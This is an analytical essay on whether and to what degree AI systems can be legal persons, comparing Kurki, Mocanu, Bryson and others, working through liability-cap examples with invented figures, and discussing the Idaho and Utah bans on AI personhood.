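Suppose a statute allows a hospital to set up an AI purchasing agent with €2 million of its own. The agent orders supplies in its own name, owns them until the hospital collects them, and can sue and be sued. Nothing protects it from deletion, and the hospital may switch it off at any time. The agent orders €400,000 of surgical gloves, and the supplier delivers them but isn't paid.

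On the orthodox view, the agent owes €400,000, so it has a duty and is a legal person. A follower of Gray might object that a program cannot hold a duty and that the debt must belong to the hospital. Both views give a yes-or-no answer to whether the agent is a legal person, but the supplier still doesn't know what happens if the hospital deletes the agent the next morning.

Kurki would check which incidents of legal personhood the agent has. It can own property, benefit from contracts and sue, which are passive incidents. It also has both active incidents, since it can act in law and is liable for its debts. But the hospital owns it, no rule protects its existence, and an attack on it would count as damage to the hospital's property. Kurki would probably say that it has some features of legal personhood without being a person outright, as he did of the program running the bank's subsidiary.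 He would also see the agent's assets and debts as a platform belonging to the hospital. This view helps show the risk to the supplier, who would have nobody left to sue if the agent were deleted and its remaining money returned to the hospital. Lawmakers could require the hospital to settle the agent's debts first, as companies must normally do before they dissolve. The hospital would owe that duty to the supplier, so the duty would not make the agent any more of a person.

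On Mocanu's gradient, the agent is a person for the purpose of buying supplies. Its function justifies giving it money and the power to contract, which is already more than Schirmer's servants have, since they trade on their master's account. Its function doesn't justify a right to liberty, but it might justify a ban on deleting the agent while orders are outstanding, because it couldn't reliably complete purchases if it could be deleted partway through.

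The difficulty comes when one asks how much of a person the agent is. By Kurki's list in the table above, an infant has six passive incidents and no active ones, while the agent has three passive and two active. If every incident counts the same, the infant leads six to five. If an active incident counts for more than one and a half times as much as a passive one, the agent is more of a person than the infant. Few people would accept this result, and it depends entirely on the weights. With several dimensions the problem disappears, because the infant is further along in protection and the agent in commerce, and nobody has to add the two.

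A LessWrong post, *Legal Personhood for Models Novelli et al and Mocanu*, similarly argues that it is wrong to call a child or a company "more" or "less" of a legal person than an adult, and compares them to partly overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. The post discusses a later chapter by Mocanu on assets and liability, and objects that it would be immoral to bar an AI capable of joy and suffering from ever asserting a right not to be deleted.

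That objection shows a difference between the theories. If the purchasing agent could suffer, its function would still be to buy gloves, and a rule that grants only what the function requires would not protect it for its own sake. Kurki's theory can account for this change, because a being that can suffer has ultimate value and can be owed duties. Mocanu criticises Kurki for not explaining why ultimate value should matter to legal status, and thinks it moves the question into ethics. She is right that it does, but function alone cannot replace ultimate value as a reason to protect the agent for its own sake.

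### From personhood to legal status

Mocanu continued this work in her doctoral thesis, *Beyond persons and things: the legal status of AI systems in the European Union*, which UCLouvain's *Thèses soutenues* lists under 2024. The title refers to legal status, whereas the 2022 article was about legal personhood. Mocanu and Pierre Walckiers, a doctoral researcher at UCLouvain, explain what this change involves in an article published in April 2026 in *Métamorphoses du (sujet de) droit*, an issue of the French journal Droit & Philosophie. They credit the thesis with the method and with using the gradient to describe categories between or beyond things and persons.

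Legal status is the whole set of rules that apply to an entity, so everything has one, including a bicycle. Mocanu and Walckiers extend Kurki's incidents from personhood to legal status in general, which departs from Kurki more clearly than anything in the 2022 article. On this view, the hospital's lawyers could describe the purchasing agent's powers, debts and owner in full without first deciding whether it is a person. The extension also makes the sorites problem somewhat less pressing, because that problem is urgent only where a rule depends on the word "person".

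Mocanu and Walckiers also give up the single scale, and their gradient is a space with several axes. They take this idea from the "multispectral" framework of the American scholar Joshua Gellers and adapt it to civil law. The axes are supposed to reflect the types of incidents that matter for an AI system's capacities and relations. Mocanu and Walckiers contrast their model with that of the Belgian scholar Marie-Sophie de Clippele, who arranges entities along a vertical axis from things through commons and "subjects of interest" up to persons.

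But they never list the axes, so nobody can say where the purchasing agent stands or how far it is from a company. The obvious candidates would be protection, commerce and liability, which are close to the three contexts in which Kurki already discusses AI.

The article also responds to a rival view, held by the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, that moral status comes from how people relate to an entity and not from its inner properties. For example, the owner of a robot pet treats it as a companion first and wonders only later whether it understands anything. This view avoids having to prove that a machine has a mind. Mocanu and Walckiers report several objections to it, including that it seems to require a fresh judgement in every case and that some relations are oppressive. Critics of the approach that starts from properties ask why one property should count more than another.

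Mocanu and Walckiers call their approach a hybrid. They treat relations as the result of capacities. The ability to communicate, for example, allows a system to take part in social and legal life. Lawmakers would consider a system's salient characteristics and the socially beneficial goals that a status could serve. This makes capacities primary, and a follower of Coeckelbergh could fairly reply that relations no longer come first. The goals are broader than function was in 2022, and could include protecting a system that people have come to care about. Mocanu and Walckiers leave the list of goals to democratic debate. That is reasonable, but the theory alone doesn't determine whether the purchasing agent should be safe from deletion.

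They choose among possible statuses by looking for coherence, using reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls developed for questions of justice and Kurki used for legal personhood. It involves comparing judgements about particular cases with general principles and background theories, and adjusting each until they fit together. Kurki could start from firm beliefs, such as that a newborn is a person, but there are few firm beliefs about AI beyond the common one that AI systems are things. A legal system that treated all AI systems as things, with compulsory insurance for the harm they cause, could also be coherent. Checking for coherence can reveal a badly designed status, but it doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer a gradient.

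Mocanu and Walckiers ultimately expect the theory to produce a toolbox of legal statuses, with "discrete options" that are all available at the same time. They want to avoid both a separate status for every system and one status for all of them. This is better for the hospital's supplier than a continuous scale, since anyone who delivers €400,000 worth of gloves on credit needs to know beforehand what the buyer can own and who pays if the buyer disappears. A legislature would still have to assign systems to categories, and it would face the threshold question again with any system that fell between two.

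## The case against legal personhood for AI, and whether degrees answer it

Objections to making robots legally responsible are older than the European Parliament's idea of an electronic person. In September 2010, two British research councils invited experts in technology, law and the arts to a retreat, where they drew up rules for people who design, sell and use robots. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics*, which sets out these rules, states that "a robot is never legally responsible for anything". The experts regarded robots as tools and held that a human is to blame when one causes damage. They admitted that the person responsible may be hard to identify, and suggested a register of robots like Britain's register of cars. Two of the experts, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the roboticist Alan Winfield, later signed the best-known protest against electronic persons.

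### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote that protest in March 2018 as an open letter to the European Commission, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). More than 150 experts had signed it by mid-April, when *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported on it, and the campaign's website later listed 285 signatories from the EU. They included well-known roboticists such as Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, as well as lawyers, bioethicists, a psychiatrist and managers from French engineering trade associations. The trade association managers are surprising signatories, because a common complaint about electronic persons was that they would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

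The signatories dispute Parliament's premise that it may be impossible to prove who is liable for what a self-learning robot does. They say Parliament overestimates even the most advanced robots and is partly influenced by science fiction, but they don't explain how a victim would trace the harm. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, two speakers suggested that human involvement could still be traced. The RENFORCE writer, who signed after the seminar, also asks how a robot can be free of outside control if somebody had to build it. This is a limited objection, since people can build systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

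In the letter, the signatories reject three existing kinds of legal status as models for robots. They argue that a robot with the legal status of a human being would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The sociologist James Hughes, who thinks future robots might deserve rights, told Gizmodo that this argument is circular, because it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. Such rights also go well beyond what Parliament had in mind, which was a duty to pay for damage. A right to citizenship would follow from that duty only if legal statuses came as complete sets.

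The signatories also reject companies as a model because, they argue, human beings represent and direct a company, whereas no one does this for a robot. But people could represent and direct a robot too, as they do with the hospital's purchasing agent.

The third model is a trust in which a human trustee would manage the robot and its assets. In Solum's thought experiment, by contrast, the AI was the trustee. The signatories object that trusts are extremely complex, would not solve the liability problem and would still need a human being as a last resort. A victim might well see the need for a human as an advantage.

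These are objections to copying an existing status in full. The signatories don't discuss a status with only one duty and enough property to perform it, although this is close to what Parliament's rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, had described. Before the vote, she told members that electronic personality could be part of a compulsory insurance scheme, for cases where nobody could fully attribute responsibility to a human. Even so, 285 members voted to delete the passage.

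A harder objection to answer is about who has the authority to grant AI personhood. At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU has the power to create a new kind of person. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, are much more open to AI personhood than the signatories, but they agree that this decision belongs to the member states. Dividing personhood into degrees doesn't remove this objection, though the EU might find a narrow rule on electronic contracts easier to justify than a new category of person.

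### Tin, the United Nations and a Swiss bank

Bryson had already made a more careful case in 2017 with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They define a legal person much as Gray did and treat the status as a useful fiction. Lawmakers can confer it on almost anything, so the question is whether doing so serves the legal system's purposes. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant name two purposes, advancing the material interests of the persons the law already recognises and enforcing moral rights that are weighty enough. If a human's moral rights conflict with equally weighty rights of a non-human, they think the human's should prevail. They accept that this is a mild form of speciesism.

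They think AI personhood is morally unnecessary. No robot passes an agreed test of consciousness, and nobody has to build one that would. A country could ban such machines, as it might ban human cloning, or let only individual makers build them, on a small scale. Even a robot with moral rights would not automatically get legal ones, because lawmakers would first have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing persons.

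Advice not to build such a machine is little use once somebody has built it. Some philosophers also doubt that consciousness is the right test. *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* describes work in which Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar set sentience aside and start from John Rawls's account of what makes someone a full member of society.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant spend more time on the drawbacks, and draw their evidence from earlier legal fictions that went wrong. The International Tin Council was an organisation of states with its own legal personality. Its members used it to try to corner the world tin market, and it borrowed heavily while the plan looked promising. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the member states were not liable for them, because the creditors' contracts were with the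 Council.

The United Nations has the opposite problem, since it has money but is hard to sue. The International Court of Justice decided early on that the UN could bring claims against states. The UN's responsibility for its own breaches was not confirmed until more than half a century later, and in 2017 there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. The legal status of the Bank for International Settlements is confusing. The states that founded it in 1930 wanted a company limited by shares that was also a person under international law. Some doubted that this was possible, so the founders also gave it a status under Swiss law, and a tribunal was still working out the consequences in 2002.

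An electronic person could combine these defects. A firm could give its riskiest work to a robot with little money, leaving victims to sue a robot that could not compensate them. Judges can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. An autonomous robot might have nobody behind it to hold liable. It would also need someone to represent it in court, and if it ran out of money, the usual alternatives to payment, from an apology to prison, would mean little. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn of a "legal black hole" that absorbs a human being's responsibility.

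They write that an entity can be more or less of a legal person, and that lawmakers should decide which rights and duties a robot gets instead of granting "legal personality" as a whole. They quote the International Court's view that a state has every right and duty in international law, while those of the UN depend on its "purposes and functions". Mocanu made a very similar argument from function five years later.

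The fairer criticism is that they don't follow their own method. They say a full treatment would take each right and duty in turn, yet without attempting one, they conclude that purely synthetic entities should never become persons. The Tin Council's collapse is a good reason not to let an entity borrow when nobody else is liable for its debts, but it doesn't justify forbidding an AI to own an insured account from which it pays small claims.

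Bryson (2026) goes further in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, arguing that no artefact can be a human being's peer, so making any artefact a legal person would undermine both justice and democracy. It isn't obvious why a legal person has to be anyone's peer, since a company isn't. Her argument about copying is harder to dismiss. She says that if people can manufacture something and replicate it quickly, giving it responsibility would only make it a means for capital to exercise power. This applies even to an AI with very few incidents, because a firm could split a dangerous business among a thousand agents, each with just enough money to qualify.

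### Mocanu's replies and her scheme

Mocanu replies that the critics rely on an outdated concept of personhood. This objection holds against the open letter, whose signatories reject complete packages of rights and duties. But Bryson, Diamantis and Grant divide personhood much as Mocanu does, even though they start from an old definition, so the objection doesn't hold against them.

Her other reply is that victims may find nobody to sue. Novelli and colleagues describe the same dilemma: either humans are held responsible for acts they neither intended nor could reasonably have prevented, or nobody is. But the law often does hold humans responsible for such acts. The robot ethicist Kate Darling told Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, and nobody holds the cat responsible. Making the registered owner liable regardless of fault would give victims someone to sue, though the owner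 might be unable to pay.

Mocanu proposes to set money aside in advance. Her chapter *Degrees of AI Personhood*, published in 2025 in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, turns the gradient into a practical scheme. As one commentator summarises it, a sufficiently capable system would get a limited capacity to act in law. Its owner would assign it assets, and it could make binding transactions with them, as a Roman slave could with a *peculium*. The system would be liable for harm up to the value of those assets. The level of care required of it would depend on the technical standards it met, and a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single party controls, would record its certificates. Its income would be taxable, and compulsory insurance might be necessary.

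The scheme builds on the framework of Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, who would start with a special status short of personhood for systems that meet certain standards. On their account, a system comes close to full legal personality when its owners and users risk only the resources they have committed to it. So limited liability for the people behind the AI is central to the plan, and is also what Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear most.

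In a passage quoted in *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, the American law professor Nadia Banteka argues that the more autonomous, aware or intentional AI systems become, the more reluctant the law should be to give them rights and obligations as persons. She worries that if more capable systems get more personhood, and personhood shields their developers, developers will have a reason to release highly autonomous systems before testing them properly.

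Both proposals treat personhood as a matter of degree. *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also rejects a yes-or-no answer. It describes a graph with the size and quality of an entity's bundle on one axis and its relevant characteristics on the other. Mocanu's line on that graph would slope upwards and Banteka's downwards. A legislature that accepts degrees would therefore still have to decide whether a more autonomous AI should get more personhood or less.

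### A €2 million accident

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the owner's liability. Suppose a certified AI runs a cold store and rents space to pharmacies in its own name. It has €100,000 in assets, provided by its owner, and €500,000 of insurance. It mismanages the cooling and spoils medicines worth €2 million. The assets and insurance together cover €600,000, which leaves €1.4 million of the loss uncovered.

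| Arrangement | AI's assets pay | Insurer pays | Owner pays | Pharmacies lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is liable, owner's liability capped at the assigned assets | €100,000 | €500,000 | Nothing more | €1.4 million |
| AI is liable, no cap, owner solvent | €100,000 | €500,000 | €1.4 million | Nothing |
| AI is a thing, owner liable and solvent | – | €500,000 | €1.5 million | Nothing |
| AI is a thing, owner liable but bankrupt | – | €500,000 | Nothing | €1.5 million |

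With the cap, the pharmacies bear the remaining €1.4 million and recover 30 cents for every euro they lost. Without it, the owner pays that €1.4 million. Since the owner also supplied the AI's €100,000, the accident costs them €1.5 million in total, the same as if the AI were a thing. Personhood without a cap therefore changes little except which account the money comes from first.

Personhood does help a little if the owner is bankrupt. The owner's other creditors cannot claim the AI's €100,000, so the pharmacies lose €1.4 million instead of €1.5 million. That saves them 5 per cent of the damage, and lawmakers could achieve the same result by requiring a protected fund.

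The cap can also discourage spending on safety, as Banteka worries. Suppose a backup cooling system costs €200,000 and would remove a one-in-five chance of the accident. It is worth buying, because it would prevent €400,000 of expected damage. Without a cap, a solvent owner and the insurer together bear that whole expected loss. With the cap, they bear only a fifth of €600,000, or €120,000. Even if the insurer passed on its entire saving through a lower premium, the owner would do better not to buy the backup.

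Mocanu's scheme could address this in two ways. The certifying body could refuse a certificate to any cold store without backup cooling, which works if the body knows which precautions matter. Or the law could require €2 million of insurance. The pharmacies would then recover everything despite the cap, and the premium would reflect the full risk. But the insurance would work just as well if the law treated the AI as a thing.

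The cap on the owner's liability is easier to defend for contracts than for accidents involving strangers. A pharmacy can check the AI's assets and insurance before handing over medicines, and can ask for more cover or go elsewhere, but a cyclist hit by a delivery robot has no such choice. A legislature that wanted to try Mocanu's scheme could therefore cap the owner's liability for the AI's contracts and leave it unlimited for injuries to strangers.

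### The bans in Idaho and Utah

In the United States, Idaho passed a law ruling out AI personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. The two statutes prevent courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI systems, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons, according to the abstract of *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, which is reproduced in *A detour in the debate?* (2025). *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* counts a dozen states where bills have been introduced to exclude AI from personhood.

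Supporters of laws that deny AI personhood can point to American courts' use of analogy. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of personhood for AI and thinks one argument for it could draw on the rights corporations already have. A statute can rule out that argument before a court accepts it.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticizes the reasoning behind the bans. It argues that legislators borrowed the idea that a person is whatever is genetically human from laws that declare embryos to be persons. That idea cannot explain why companies are persons. The criticism weakens the rationale more than the bans themselves, because a legislature could instead give the open letter's reason, that companies have human beings behind them.

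The scope of the bans is less clear. Suppose a Utah agency let the cold-store AI own its €100,000 and pay claims from it, but gave it no other incident. On the orthodox view, the AI would be a person because it had a right and a duty, so the agency would have broken the law. On Kurki's view, two incidents are far too few to make it a person, so the ban would not apply. Mocanu's 2022 article points to a third answer, that the AI is a person for the purpose of paying claims. The judge would then have to decide whether the statute covers such limited persons.

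A judge would probably look at what the legislature was trying to prevent. If Utah had a rule like Virginia's on delivery robots, the rule would conflict with the ban under the orthodox reading, although nobody thinks a robot on a pavement threatens the status of human beings. Kurki's reading avoids this conflict, but it would let an agency add incidents one by one until somebody objected. To prevent that, a legislature would have to name the incidents it wanted to rule out, for example by forbidding AI systems to own property or make contracts in their own name.

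The bans also constrain lawmakers less than they seem to, because one legislature normally cannot bind the next by an ordinary statute. A later law could give the cold-store AI its account and state that this doesn't make it a person.

Bayern's ownerless company might not even need that. The bans are aimed at AI systems, not companies. If a state's company law allowed an AI to run a company with no members, the company would formally own the property and owe the debts. Kurki would say the AI had become a legal person, but a court in Idaho or Utah could rule that the company is the only legal person involved and leave the AI in charge of it.
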